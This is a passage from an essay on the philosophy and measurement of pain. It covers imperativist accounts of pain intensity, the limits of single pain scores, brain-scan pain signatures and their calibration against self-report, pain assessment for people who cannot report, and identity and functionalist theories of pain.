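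The main objection is that if the unpleasantness of a toothache is just bad news about a tooth, taking a painkiller would be like shooting the messenger. There would be reason to treat the tooth, but there seems to be no reason to stop the unpleasantness. Bain, Brady and Corns (2015), in *The Philosophy of Pain*, describe a more extreme version of the problem. A patient with allodynia, a condition in which harmless touch hurts, is in agony because someone is stroking her forearm. Her arm is fine, so the news is false, but she obviously has a reason to make the stroking stop.

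*Why Take Painkillers?* (Bain 2017) offers evaluativists two replies to the objection. The first adds that people want not to have unpleasant experiences, and the second appeals to the fact that pain is a perception and not merely a belief. The second reply is partly persuasive, since believing that a tooth is rotten is very different from feeling it ache, but it doesn't explain why perceiving something bad should itself be bad. The first reply works better, but it makes evaluativism depend on the desires it was meant to do without.

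The second theory is imperativism, which says that a pain is a command from the body. For Klein, the pain of a sprained ankle is a command to protect the ankle, for example by keeping weight off it. A command isn't true or false, and people can understand one without obeying it. This gives Klein a natural way to describe asymbolics. Griffith and Kind compare them to someone who hears a police officer shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" but doesn't realise that the officer means them. Imperativism doesn't depend on Klein's reading, though. In *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, Martinez sketches a version based on Grahek's reading.

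That commands can be ignored is also a weakness of Klein's theory. Bain and colleagues report an objection from the philosophers Murat Aydede and Matthew Fulkerson that pain is less like police ordering a crowd to disperse than like police using a water cannon. Most of us can't ignore the pain of a severe burn, and a theory of pain should explain why. Klein can reply that we can't help caring about our bodies, but then much of the explanation comes from the caring and not from the command.

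### Can a command make one pain twice another?

A theory of pain should also explain how pains can differ in strength. If a pain is a command, it isn't obvious what could make one command twice as strong as another. In *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, Klein and Martínez answer that a command includes a ranking of possible outcomes.

Klein and Martínez start with the order "Raise money for Oxfam!" It can mean that any amount will do, or that the more you raise, the better. You obey both versions by raising £5, but only the second ranks raising £500 above raising £5. So a command can rank outcomes as well as divide them into obeyed and disobeyed. It can even rank some outcomes in which you disobey it above some in which you obey it. Their example is Autovon, a Cold War American telephone network in which each call had a priority. An "immediate" call took precedence over a "routine" one but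 gave way to a "flash" call.

Suppose you have a burnt hand and a sore ankle, and can look after only one of them. If both pains rank looking after the hand above looking after the ankle, the pain in the hand is more intense. This doesn't work for two pains that command the same thing, such as pains in the same ankle on Monday and Tuesday, so Klein and Martínez compare how each pain ranks that action against a different one. If Monday's pain ranks resting the ankle above catching a train, and Tuesday's ranks catching the train higher, Monday's pain is more intense.

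So far this only puts pains in order. To get ratios, Klein and Martínez add amounts of some other good to the rankings. Suppose that one pain's ranking places being free of the pain level with having it and gaining $1, and that another pain's ranking does the same with $2. They say that if the rankings are consistent in the right way, we can call the second pain twice as intense as the first.

The answer may depend on which good is used to measure the pains. If the same two pains were equivalent to one and three hours of extra sleep, the second would be three times as intense when measured in sleep, but twice as intense when measured in dollars. Someone who wanted a single answer would have to explain why one of these goods is the right unit.

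Klein and Martínez also mention gambles, which avoid this problem because they involve no money or sleep. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain headache and a coin toss between a migraine and no pain. If no pain counts as 0 and the headache as −1, the migraine must count as −2, twice as bad as the headache, because half of −2 is −1. But attitudes to risk affect the result. Someone who hates taking chances would prefer the certain headache even if the migraine felt exactly twice as bad, so their choices would make the migraine look worse than that.

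Klein and Martínez show how "twice as intense" could have a meaning for pain, but they leave open whether pain really has a ratio scale. They accept that people in laboratory tasks consistently judge one pain to be a multiple of another, but cite the objection that these tasks assume people can judge ratios. They also doubt that pain intensity has a true zero. The bottom of a pain scale seems to be the absence of pain rather than a pain with no intensity, just as silence is the absence of sound.

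It is also unclear whether their account describes how strong a pain feels or how bad it is. They say that a more intense pain makes people give up more to deal with it, which sounds closer to how bad it is. Asymbolia makes this problem worse. On Klein's view, the patient's pain still commands as forcefully as anyone's, but the patient might not give up even a dollar to end it. Measuring the pain by the patient's choices would therefore put it near zero, despite the force of the command. Nobody has a way to measure the command's ranking except through what people say and do.

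### What a single score leaves out

The usual request to rate "your pain" doesn't separate how strong the pain is from how unpleasant it is. This does little harm when the two rise and fall together, as they often do, but it matters when a treatment changes one much more than the other.

Suppose a woman with cancer would rate her pain 7 for strength and 8 for unpleasantness before a cingulotomy, and 7 and 2 after it. If her doctor asks her only to rate "your pain" and she rates its strength, her score stays at 7 and the operation seems to have failed. If she rates its unpleasantness, her score falls from 8 to 2 and the operation seems very successful. Neither answer is a mistake, but her doctor can't tell from the score whether she rated strength or unpleasantness.

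For most moral purposes, it is better to ask how unpleasant a pain is. Shriver argues that pain is bad in itself because it is unpleasant, and Bain supports this with an example. Stan, a man about to die peacefully, is walking on a beach at sunset. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone, and the brief pain distracts him from the last moment of the sunset. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him just as much. The stone doesn't injure or upset him, but the first version still seems slightly worse for him, and the only relevant difference is that the pain was unpleasant.

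A doctor who wants to relieve suffering should therefore ask how much the pain bothers the patient. The doctor should also ask how strong it is, because strong pain can be a sign of injury even in someone who doesn't mind it. Some of Berthier and colleagues' patients seriously injured themselves outside the laboratory because they did not pull away. They needed help even if an unpleasantness score of 0 would have been accurate for them.

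## Brain scans as a measure of pain

Doctors usually ask patients how strong their pain is and how much it bothers them. A brain scan might let doctors check the answer, or replace it when the patient can't give one. Looking at a few brain regions is unlikely to be enough, because Roger still felt and minded pain after losing most of the regions that were supposed to make it unpleasant. Researchers have instead trained computers to find patterns across the brain that go with high pain ratings. The best known of these patterns is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), which the American neuroscientist Tor Wager and his colleagues published in 2013. They wanted it because they considered self-report "an imperfect measure" and because the very young, the very old and people with cognitive impairments may be unable to report their pain (quoted in Cocks, 2016, *An imperfect measure*).

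### How the Neurologic Pain Signature works

An fMRI scanner records activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Wager and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers while heating their forearms to temperatures from warm to painful, and the volunteers rated what they felt. They then used a computer to find a weight for each voxel, so that multiplying every voxel's activity by its weight and adding up the results would give a number close to the volunteer's rating. A positive weight means more activity in that voxel goes with more pain, and a negative weight means it goes with less.

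Because there are far more voxels than people, a computer can always find weights that reproduce the ratings used to fit them, even if the scans contain only noise. The researchers therefore grouped voxels whose signals rise and fall together, to leave far fewer weights to fit, and tested the weights on people whose data the computer had not used.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and anyone can apply them to a new scan. Suppose the brain had only three voxels, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. A scan showing activity of 4, 2 and 1 would score 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.4. If a hotter probe raised the activity to 6, 3 and 1, the score would be 3.7.

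The score is objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on what the new person says about their pain. But the weights came from other people's ratings, so the score has the same limits as those ratings. If a rating of 8 doesn't mean twice as much pain as a 4, a pattern trained to predict ratings can't show that one pain is twice as bad as another.

### What it tracks within one person

Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015) summarise the early tests of the NPS in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*. In 90% to 100% of the volunteers, it distinguished pain from harmless warmth, from waiting for pain, from remembering it, and from looking at pictures that reminded them of a social rejection. It followed people's ratings more closely than it followed the temperature of the probe, and the opioid remifentanil lowered it substantially, so it does not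 simply reflect the probe's heat.

Woo and colleagues then tested whether the NPS score also changes when people alter their own pain by thinking about it differently. They heated the forearms of 33 people to six temperatures between 44.3 °C and 49.3 °C. On some runs, the volunteers used mental images and silent self-talk to make the heat feel worse or milder. Their pain ratings rose and fell as intended, by about the same amount at each temperature. The NPS score rose steeply with temperature, but the mental strategies had no detectable effect on it. However, the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that is involved in motivation, was more active when people made the pain milder and less active when they made it worse.

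As with placebos, the volunteers' pain may really have changed, or they may only have given the number that the instructions seemed to call for. Woo and colleagues favour a real change, partly because activity in the pathway between the nucleus accumbens and the prefrontal cortex predicts pain ratings. This argument is weak, because activity that helps a person choose a number would also predict the number. Their better argument is that the nucleus accumbens also affects how animals behave when in pain, and animals aren't trying to please an experimenter.

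I would expect most readers to believe the volunteers, at least partly.

Doing so treats their ratings as better evidence than the scan, although the scan was meant to improve on ratings. The NPS also misses most of the placebo effect, so it seems to leave out much of the mind's contribution to pain.

### A second signature

In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, Woo, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) tried to capture what the NPS leaves out. They used 6,740 scans from 137 people, each showing the response to a single burst of heat, and statistically removed the effects of temperature and the NPS score. They then looked for a pattern that predicted the remaining variation in each person's ratings, and combined these patterns across people to produce the SIIPS, the pattern that changed in the placebo study of 392 people. Some of its regions receive pain signals from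 the spinal cord. Others, including the nucleus accumbens and parts of the prefrontal cortex, hardly respond to the temperature of the probe.

Researchers usually judge such a pattern by how much it explains of the variance in pain ratings, which measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. In 46 new people, the SIIPS explained about 7% of the variance that the NPS could not, and the NPS explained about 6% that the SIIPS could not. Together, including the variance that both could explain, they accounted for about a quarter of the variance across all the groups tested.

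That is modest, but a scan of a single burst of heat is very noisy. When the researchers averaged 25 scans at a time, the two patterns explained 89% of the variance in average ratings. They had grouped together scans with similar ratings, but the computer wasn't given any information about which groups had the higher ratings. They point out that researchers could also group scans by treatment, which would be useful in drug trials. Averaging would be less useful to a doctor with one patient, because the doctor would need 25 scans of the same pain and would normally have to ask the patient whether it was the same.

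The SIIPS also explains some of the effect of expectation on pain ratings. In one experiment, 17 people rated the same medium heat at 3.4 after a sound they had learned to associate with mild pain, and at 5.1 after a sound they associated with severe pain. The part of this difference that the SIIPS explained was significant only on a one-sided test, which is less strict, but a second experiment with 29 people had a similar result.

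### Comparing one person with another

So far, brain scans have mostly predicted which of a person's own pains they will rate higher. Two large studies reached opposite conclusions about whether scans can also predict which people will give higher ratings to the same stimulus.

Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation*, applied heat of 48 °C to 101 people aged 14 to 44. Their average pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10. The NPS score rose in all of them during the heat, and it was higher at 48 °C than at 47 °C. But people with higher scores did not tend to give higher ratings. The correlation was 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The researchers also trained a new pattern on their own data, but it did little better.

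Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six datasets from China, the United States and South Korea, covering 1,046 people. They used 199 people's responses to laser pulses to train a new pattern, the Neuroimaging-based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity (NIPS), specifically to predict differences in pain sensitivity between people. When they tested it on others, the correlations between predicted and measured sensitivity ranged from 0.20 to 0.56.

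Squaring a correlation gives a rough share of the variance explained:

| Test | People | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeppli and colleagues: heat, NPS | 101 | 0.002 | practically 0% |
| Hoeppli and colleagues: heat, their own pattern | 101 | 0.13 | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues: laser, new volunteers | 200 | 0.50 | about 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues: pressure on a fingernail | 358–371 | 0.20–0.28 | 4–8% |
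| Zhang and colleagues: heat | 124 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues: laser, patients with nerve pain after shingles | 16 | 0.56 | 31% |

The pressure figures are standardised regression coefficients, which are only roughly comparable with the other correlations. The highest figure is the least certain because it comes from just 16 patients. The true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the NIPS could explain between 1% and 70% of the variance.

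Zhang and colleagues attribute earlier failures to small samples. When they trained their own model on 70 people or fewer, its predictions were worse than guessing the average rating for everyone. With about 100 people it explained 6% of the variance, and it became reliable only when the whole sample reached about 150. A small sample could well explain why Hoeppli and colleagues' own pattern failed.

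This explanation is less convincing for the NPS, which other researchers had already trained. Hoeppli and colleagues had only one correlation to test, and 101 people would usually be enough to detect one of 0.3. Their result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.2, so the NPS may be weakly related to differences between people, but probably not strongly. Zhang and colleagues' results partly agree, since the NPS predicted who gave higher ratings in some of their data but not all.

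The studies also disagree about sound. Hoeppli and colleagues found that people who rated a tone as louder had more activity in the auditory cortex, but found no similar relationship for pain. Zhang and colleagues found clearer relationships for pain than for sound. A small sample alone doesn't easily explain this reversal. The two teams used different stimuli and scanners, but a marker that depends on such details would not be reliable, as Hoeppli and colleagues say about earlier conflicts.

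The 25% figure for laser pulses also calls for some caution. Zhang and colleagues sorted volunteers into two groups by their sensitivity to pain, and combined their ratings of a pulse that both groups received. This pulse was the stronger of two for the more sensitive group and the weaker of two for the less sensitive group. Leknes and colleagues' experiment with moderate heat showed that the alternative stimulus can change both how people rate a stimulus and how their brains respond to it. The NIPS may therefore have detected some of this difference in context. That can't fully explain the 25%, because the NIPS also explained 15% to 23% of the variance within each group when tested on pulses that only that group received.

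### What the figures allow for one patient

Ratings from the volunteers who received the laser pulse averaged 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Guessing 4.5 for every new volunteer would therefore be within about 3.4 points of the actual rating 95% of the time. A scan that explains 24% of the variance narrows this margin to about 2.9 points, so if it predicts a 5, the actual rating could be anywhere from about 2 to 8.

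Ranking people is also difficult. If ratings and predictions follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that the person with the higher predicted score gives the higher rating in two out of three pairs. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens in 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. An insurer therefore couldn't use such a scan to show that a claimant is exaggerating. Hoeppli and colleagues warn against such legal uses.

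Zhang and colleagues increased the share of variance in pain ratings that their model predicted to 36% by adding questionnaires and other pain tests. Larger samples will probably help too. But even a perfect model would predict people's ratings, which can differ when their pain is the same. If Anna and Ben feel the same pain but Ben always gives lower numbers, the model would give Ben a lower score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some people tend to rate everything highly, including sounds and lights, and that this may account for part of what their model predicts.

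Hoeppli and colleagues think the differences in ratings mostly reflect real differences in pain. People with low, moderate and high ratings had similar levels of anxiety and depression, and those with low ratings needed a larger rise from 43 °C before they reported a change. That fits lower sensitivity, but the researchers also measured these changes through ratings, and someone who uses only the bottom of the scale might be slow to move up it.

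### Chronic pain and resting measures

In all of these experiments, the researchers could switch the pain on and off and see what changed in the brain, which they can't do with a back that always aches. Fillingim, Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues instead searched the UK Biobank, a health database with about half a million participants, for lasting signs of pain in blood tests, genetic data, bone scans and brain scans taken at rest (*Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions*, 2025).

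The study judged each marker by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without the condition. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The biological markers did fairly well at identifying diseases that often cause pain, such as gout (0.83 from blood tests) and multiple sclerosis (0.87 from brain scans). But for pain that people reported in places such as the back or knee, the AUC was only 0.50 to 0.62. Adding psychosocial information, such as mood, sleep and occupation, raised the AUC to between 0.71 and 0.92.

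This doesn't mean that low mood or poor sleep caused the pain, since pain can cause both. Part of the advantage may come from comparing one self-report with another, because people who readily report poor sleep may also readily report pain. The study doesn't test the NPS, which needs a scan taken during a painful stimulus. The study does show that a test that detects a disease well can still be poor at detecting the pain that often comes with it.

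Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, is much cheaper than fMRI. In *Bridging the Gap in Pain Measurement with a Brain-Based Index*, Meli Segning, Bouhali and colleagues (2025) used a wireless headset to record people at rest for five minutes. Their index, Piq, measures moment-to-moment variation in the strength of brain waves between 13 and 30 cycles per second. With a cut-off of 10%, it correctly classified 97.8% of recordings with pain and 88.2% of those without. Its correlation with people's pain ratings was 0.60.

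The evidence for these figures is thin, although they look better than any from the scanner. Just three people supplied 110 of the 155 recordings, and only eight of the 48 participants had no pain. The researchers also chose which electrode to analyse according to where each patient said it hurt, so the index depends on self-report. They always used the same electrode for people without pain.

Larsson and Eriksson (2026) write in *Beyond Pain Scores* that no single biological marker of pain is in routine clinical use. They expect markers to help doctors understand what is causing a patient's pain or choose a treatment, rather than replace what the patient says.

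### Can a device correct the ratings it learned from?

The only reason to think that the NPS measures pain is that its scores agree with people's ratings. If a patient reports 8 and the scan indicates 3, it seems odd to trust the scan, because the evidence for its accuracy comes from ratings like the patient's. Better scanners and larger samples would not solve this more basic problem. A discussion published by IASP describes it as an "unavoidable circularity" in attempts to measure pain purely from outside.

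The obvious reply is that thermometers were also first judged against what people felt. People could feel that some things were hotter than others before they had instruments, and they would not have trusted a thermometer that gave a lower reading for boiling water than for snow. Yet we now use thermometers to correct our sense of touch. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but we accept that it has a single temperature.

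In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang traced how scientists came to trust thermometers. Granados Mateo retells the main steps in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Scientists first needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was not an ideal choice, because water does not always boil at the same temperature. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Scientists eventually found that steam at a standard pressure was more reliable.

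They also had to choose between instruments that agreed at the fixed points but not in between. NYU lecture notes on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* give an example in which a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, an alcohol one 44 °C and a water one 26 °C. Nobody could check which was right without already having a trustworthy thermometer. In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault got around this by testing which kind of thermometer agreed best with others of its own kind. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove they were right.

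Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. So a device trained on ratings might still be used to correct them.

#### Where pain differs from temperature

Pain research has no good equivalent of steam, which provides a fixed point for calibrating thermometers. Heat of 48 °C is easy to reproduce, but people's ratings of the pain it causes cover nearly the whole scale. The absence of pain might serve as a lower fixed point, but no known event produces the same severe pain in everyone. A repeated stimulus works better within one person, although a red light or a kind acupuncturist can change how it feels.

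The brain measures also do badly on Regnault's test. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the weights of the NPS, the SIIPS and the NIPS. Different instruments can measure the same thing in different ways, so this alone doesn't disqualify them. But placebos lower the SIIPS and hardly affect the NPS. If the two measure different parts of pain, as is plausible, neither measures how much pain the person feels overall, and researchers still need ratings to decide how much each part should count.

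A deeper difference is that the thermometer corrected people's judgments about the water's temperature, not about how it felt. The water really did feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. The same problem arises in an article from IASP that compares brain scans to the thermometer a doctor uses to check for fever. A patient with a normal temperature may be wrong about having a fever, but not about feeling hot. With pain, the feeling is what we want to measure, so temperature is a poor precedent for overruling patients about their pain.

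Patients can make mistakes when they rate their pain. A device trained on many ratings could in principle correct random errors, but not an error that runs through all the ratings. Suppose a woman's pain is the same on ten occasions, but her ratings waver between 4 and 6. The errors largely cancel out in training, and the device learns to associate that brain activity with a 5. If she says 6 the next day and the device still estimates 5 from her scan, the estimate may be closer to the truth. But if she always rates her pain two points too low, the device learns to do the same.

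To find that second kind of error, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, argues that scientists can check whether their methods correctly detect when a person is conscious of something. However, detecting an experience is easier than measuring its strength. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that Michel's answer is incomplete and proposes looking for natural kinds, groups of things that share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. For pain, this might mean looking for brain activity, reflexes and behaviour that regularly occur together because they have a common cause. If a patient reported agony but showed none of the other signs, researchers would have some reason to doubt the report.

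This only works if severe pains have enough in common. Hoeppli and colleagues suggest that different people's brains may produce pain in different ways, in which case an honest patient could have an unusual pattern. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, thinks that epistemic iteration faces serious challenges when applied to consciousness. The calibration objection doesn't show that a device could never correct a report, but no current device has been shown to be reliable enough to do so. If a patient can speak, a scan that conflicts with their report is at most a reason to ask them again.

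### People who cannot report

Babies, people with severe dementia and sedated patients can't say how much pain they are in. An article posted by FPSA, a food-industry trade body, cites a review which concluded that about 70% of intensive-care patients have pain that staff don't recognise or don't treat adequately. Even a poor measure could help people who can't report their pain, because the alternative is often a guess, but it is much harder to know whether a measure works for them.

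Physicists had a similar problem with extreme cold, where familiar thermometers stopped working. According to Granados Mateo, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical device and several alcohol thermometers. None was fully reliable at that temperature, but they all gave about −40 °C, and such different instruments were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. For a patient who can't speak, the equivalent would be agreement among several signs that could each mislead for a different reason, such as a grimace, a faster heartbeat, guarding a limb, and improvement after a painkiller.

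A brain signature is harder to trust when used on its own. Researchers trained the NPS on healthy adults, and the brain of a newborn or of someone with advanced dementia differs from theirs in many ways. Meli Segning and colleagues suggest their EEG index for patients who can't report their pain, but everyone in their study had to rate their pain every 30 seconds. Larsson and Eriksson mention a study of proteins on blood platelets as a marker of pain in severe dementia. For any of these markers, researchers first need another way to tell which patients are in pain.

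The same problem affects software that reads pain from faces. These programs use artificial intelligence to find facial movements that often go with pain, such as lowering the brow, tightening the muscles around the eyes and raising the upper lip. PainChek, a phone app for people with dementia, gives a score by adding up the movements it finds in a short video of the face and the signs a carer records on a checklist, such as groaning, restlessness and changes in behaviour.

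To train or test such a program, developers need to label some faces as showing pain, and something has to replace the missing report:

| What replaces the report | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ratings from people who can speak | The patient's face may show pain differently |
| The judgment of a nurse or carer | The program may repeat the observer's mistakes |
| A painful event, such as a heel prick | The face may show fear or a reflex |

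PainChek's developers compared its scores with the Abbey Pain Scale, which carers complete by looking for similar signs. Close agreement shows that the app can do a similar job to a carer with a paper form, perhaps more consistently, but it doesn't show that either measures pain accurately. A patient with Parkinson's disease may have a stiff face, and a sedated patient may not be able to grimace, so a low score should never be a reason to withhold pain relief when the cause of pain is obvious.

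Researchers may be able to calibrate these tools better for dementia by starting in the early stages, when many people can still rate their pain. They could record each person's face alongside their ratings to learn how that person looks when they report pain. As the illness progresses, they could compare the person with their own earlier recordings. This would remove the effect of differences between people's faces, although the disease may also change a person's facial expressions.

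A newborn has no earlier pain ratings to compare with. Researchers can numb a baby's heel before a blood test and see whether the grimace disappears. If it does, the needle probably caused the grimace, but numbing would also stop a reflex that the baby didn't feel.

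## Whether a brain state could be the pain itself

If pain were a certain kind of brain activity, it would be much easier to tell whether a newborn is in pain, because finding the activity would be finding the pain, just as finding H2O is finding water. A scan alone can't establish that they are the same thing, because it can only show that they occur together. Philosophers have therefore approached the question mainly through imagined cases.

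### Pain and C-fibres

The identity theory is the claim that pain is a kind of brain activity. Philosophers' usual example is "pain is the firing of C-fibres", although hardly anyone believes this literally. C-fibres stand in for whatever neuroscientists eventually find. Actual C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry signals slowly from the body to the spinal cord. In *The Problem of Pain*, Nahmias links them to dull, throbbing pain and the faster A-fibres to sharp, stinging pain.

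The identity theory has two versions. Type identity is the claim that each kind of pain is one kind of brain activity. Token identity is the weaker claim that every particular pain is some brain event, so Monday's headache and Tuesday's could be different kinds of event. Researchers could use only type identity to work out what to look for in a new patient.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke attacked type identity in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures first published in 1972. His argument runs roughly as follows:

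1. If pain is C-fibre firing, then neither could exist without the other, because they are one thing and nothing can exist without itself.
2. It seems possible for pain to exist without C-fibre firing, and for C-fibres to fire without pain.
3. Anyone who believes the identity must therefore explain why this seems possible when it isn't.
4. Scientists can explain this for other identities, such as heat and the motion of molecules.
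5. The same explanation doesn't work for pain.

The argument depends mainly on a difference between heat and pain. Heat can exist when nobody feels it, as in an oven in an empty house, and something other than heat could in principle give us the sensation of heat. So when we think we are imagining heat without moving molecules, we are imagining something else that feels like heat. But if we imagine something that feels like pain without C-fibre firing, we are imagining pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain.

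Kripke's point is better understood as a challenge to explain why the identity seems as if it could have been false. Nahmias notes that Kripke did not offer it as an argument for dualism, the view that the mind is something more than the physical.

The main reply is that the gap is in our concepts, not in the world. We get one concept of pain by having pains and noticing what they are like, and a different concept, of C-fibres, from textbooks. A neurologist who had never felt pain could have the second without the first. We can't get from one concept to the other by reasoning alone, so pain without C-fibres would seem possible even if the two were the same thing. Nahmias describes this as one process that we can learn about in two ways, by introspection and by observation.

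This is a good answer to the challenge, but it doesn't show that the identity is true. If pain and C-fibre firing were two different things, our two concepts would be just as unconnected. Identity theorists need a separate argument, and the usual one is about causes. If activity in the nervous system is enough to make you pull your hand off a stove, then either the pain is part of that activity or it does nothing, which is hard to believe.

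Nahmias also hopes that more detailed correlations will make the identity seem less mysterious. He cites a 2003 study in which people who gave higher ratings to the same stimulus had more activity in certain brain regions, though Hoeppli and colleagues later found no such relationship in a larger sample. He accepts that correlations may never rule out a form of dualism in which brain activity produces feelings that have no effects of their own.

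If a law of nature connected each amount of brain activity with an amount of pain, a scanner could measure pain equally well whether the two were identical or merely linked. It would be useless if there were no regular link. Nahmias points out that some theories predict no such link, including the view that an immaterial mind influences how much pain we feel. A reliable scanner would be evidence against those theories, but it would not decide between identity and a form of dualism in which brain activity and pain are regularly linked.

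### The madman and the Martian

David Lewis, another American philosopher, imagined two characters in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). The madman's brain is in the state that other people's brains are in when they are in pain, but the state makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to avoid it. The Martian hates pain and tries to escape it, as we do, but he has a hydraulic mind instead of a brain like ours. When something hurts him, cavities in his feet inflate.

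Lewis thought that a madman and a Martian could both be in pain and that a good theory should allow for this. The identity theory allows for the madman, who has the right brain state, but not for the Martian, who has no C-fibres.

Functionalism has the opposite problem. On this view, a state is pain because of what causes it and what it does, whatever it is made of. A mousetrap can be made of wood, steel or glue, and it is a mousetrap because it catches mice. Similarly, the inflated cavities are pain because injury causes them and they make the Martian want relief. But the madman's state does none of the things pain does, so a functionalist has to say he isn't in pain.

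Functionalism differs from the view that pain is just behaviour. Djordjevic and Saab mention the philosopher Hilary Putnam's imagined "super-Spartans", who are trained never to show pain in words or actions. A functionalist can say that they are in pain, because their state still makes them want relief.

Lewis combined the two theories. On his view, a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain in creatures of its kind. The madman is in pain because he is in the brain state that plays that role in most humans, and the Martian is in pain because its cavities are inflated, which is the state that plays that role in Martians.

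This also lets Lewis reject the first step of Kripke's argument. He thinks "pain" works a little like "the capital of Germany". Berlin is the capital, but another city could have been. In the same way, C-fibre firing could be pain in humans, although some other state could have played that role. Kripke would object that this has an absurd consequence. If C-fibre firing had played a different role in most people, it would not have been pain, even in someone to whom it felt exactly as a toothache feels now.

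A related problem is that whether the madman is in pain depends on other people. Suppose a disease slowly gave everyone else the same strange wiring. Nothing in the madman's head would change, but his state would stop being pain once it no longer played the role of pain in most humans. It is very hard to believe that a change in other people's brains could end his pain. Lewis's only answer for a creature that was mad, alien and the only one of its kind was to deny that it could be in pain.

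Others deny that the madman is in pain. The closest real cases are patients with asymbolia, who say that a pinprick hurts but don't mind it. They are much less strange than the madman, since pins and pinches still cause what they call pain. Even so, philosophers disagree about whether they are in pain, so Lewis's intuition about the madman is a weak basis for a theory.

To measure pain, an identity theorist would measure the brain activity itself, while a functionalist would measure what the state does, such as how much it distracts the person and how much they would give up to end it. The functionalist would treat a brain scan as indirect evidence.

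Lewis's view is close to how researchers use the Neurologic Pain Signature, which they trained on one group of people and apply to others. On his view, using the signature this way could justify telling the madman that he is in severe pain while he is happily doing mathematics. But this works only if human brains are similar enough. If different people's brains produce pain in different ways, as Hoeppli and colleagues suggest, researchers would have to compare each person with a smaller and smaller group. If the group shrank to the madman alone, he would no longer be in pain on Lewis's view.

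### Bats and points of view

A Martian scientist could learn everything about the human brain and perhaps still not know what a toothache feels like to us. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What is it like to be a bat?* makes a similar point about bats, which perceive the world through sonar, a sense that doesn't work like any of ours. We can imagine having webbed arms and flying around at dusk, but we have only our own experience to imagine with, so we learn what it would be like for us to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

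Nagel thought the subjectivity of experience was a problem for any physical theory of the mind. Science usually becomes more objective by relying less on how things appear to a particular kind of creature. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge without missing anything about the lightning itself. But an experience is how things appear to someone, so a description that leaves out the appearance seems to leave out the experience.

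Daniel Dennett disagreed with Nagel. According to The Ethics Centre's *What is it like to be a bat?*, he thought scientists could discover the most important features of a bat's consciousness by observing it from outside. They can learn a lot this way, such as which differences between objects a bat can detect. But how pain feels is surely one of its most important features, and Nagel thinks this method misses it.

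Tümkaya's *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism* argues that Nagel wanted to include consciousness in an objective account, not to place it beyond science. At the end of his own essay, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences, at least partly, "in a form comprehensible to beings incapable of having those experiences".

In *Objective Phenomenology*, Lee tries to show that facts about what an experience is like can be objective. He calls a fact objective if a creature could understand it regardless of which experiences that creature is capable of having. Most facts about what experiences are like fail this test. You can form the idea of a shade of blue you have never seen by extending your ideas of similar shades, and imagine seeing red while hearing a trumpet by combining two familiar experiences. But neither method helps with an experience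 completely unlike any you can have.

Lee makes an exception for facts about structure, which describe how experiences are organised without mentioning their particular quality. For pain, these might include that one experience is closer to a second than to a third, or that experiences of a certain kind vary along two dimensions that can change separately. A Martian who had never felt pain could understand that its intensity and unpleasantness can change separately, without knowing what either is like.

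This is encouraging for measurement, because the order of a person's pains and the ratios between them are facts about structure. If Lee is right, even a creature that can't feel pain could understand these facts.

A fact can be objective in Lee's sense even if nobody could check it. He gives the example of whether the universe contains a prime number of electrons. Whether Anna's pain today is twice as strong as yesterday's could be another such fact. Lee also argues that facts about the brain leave an explanatory gap even for the structure of experience.

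### Can a pain be private?

As we saw, Djordjevic uses Wittgenstein's beetle, which only its owner can see, against Beecher's pain ratings. The beetle is part of Wittgenstein's broader attack on private language, meaning a language that only its speaker could understand. In another example, a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. His only evidence that he has recognised it correctly is his own impression. So there is no difference between using "S" correctly and seeming to, and Wittgenstein concludes that "S" has no meaning.

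If this is right, "pain" must get its meaning partly from things other people can observe, such as injuries, crying and requests for help, and we could not have learned to talk about pain if it had no regular connection with anything public. This doesn't mean that pain is just crying, or that there is nothing in the box.

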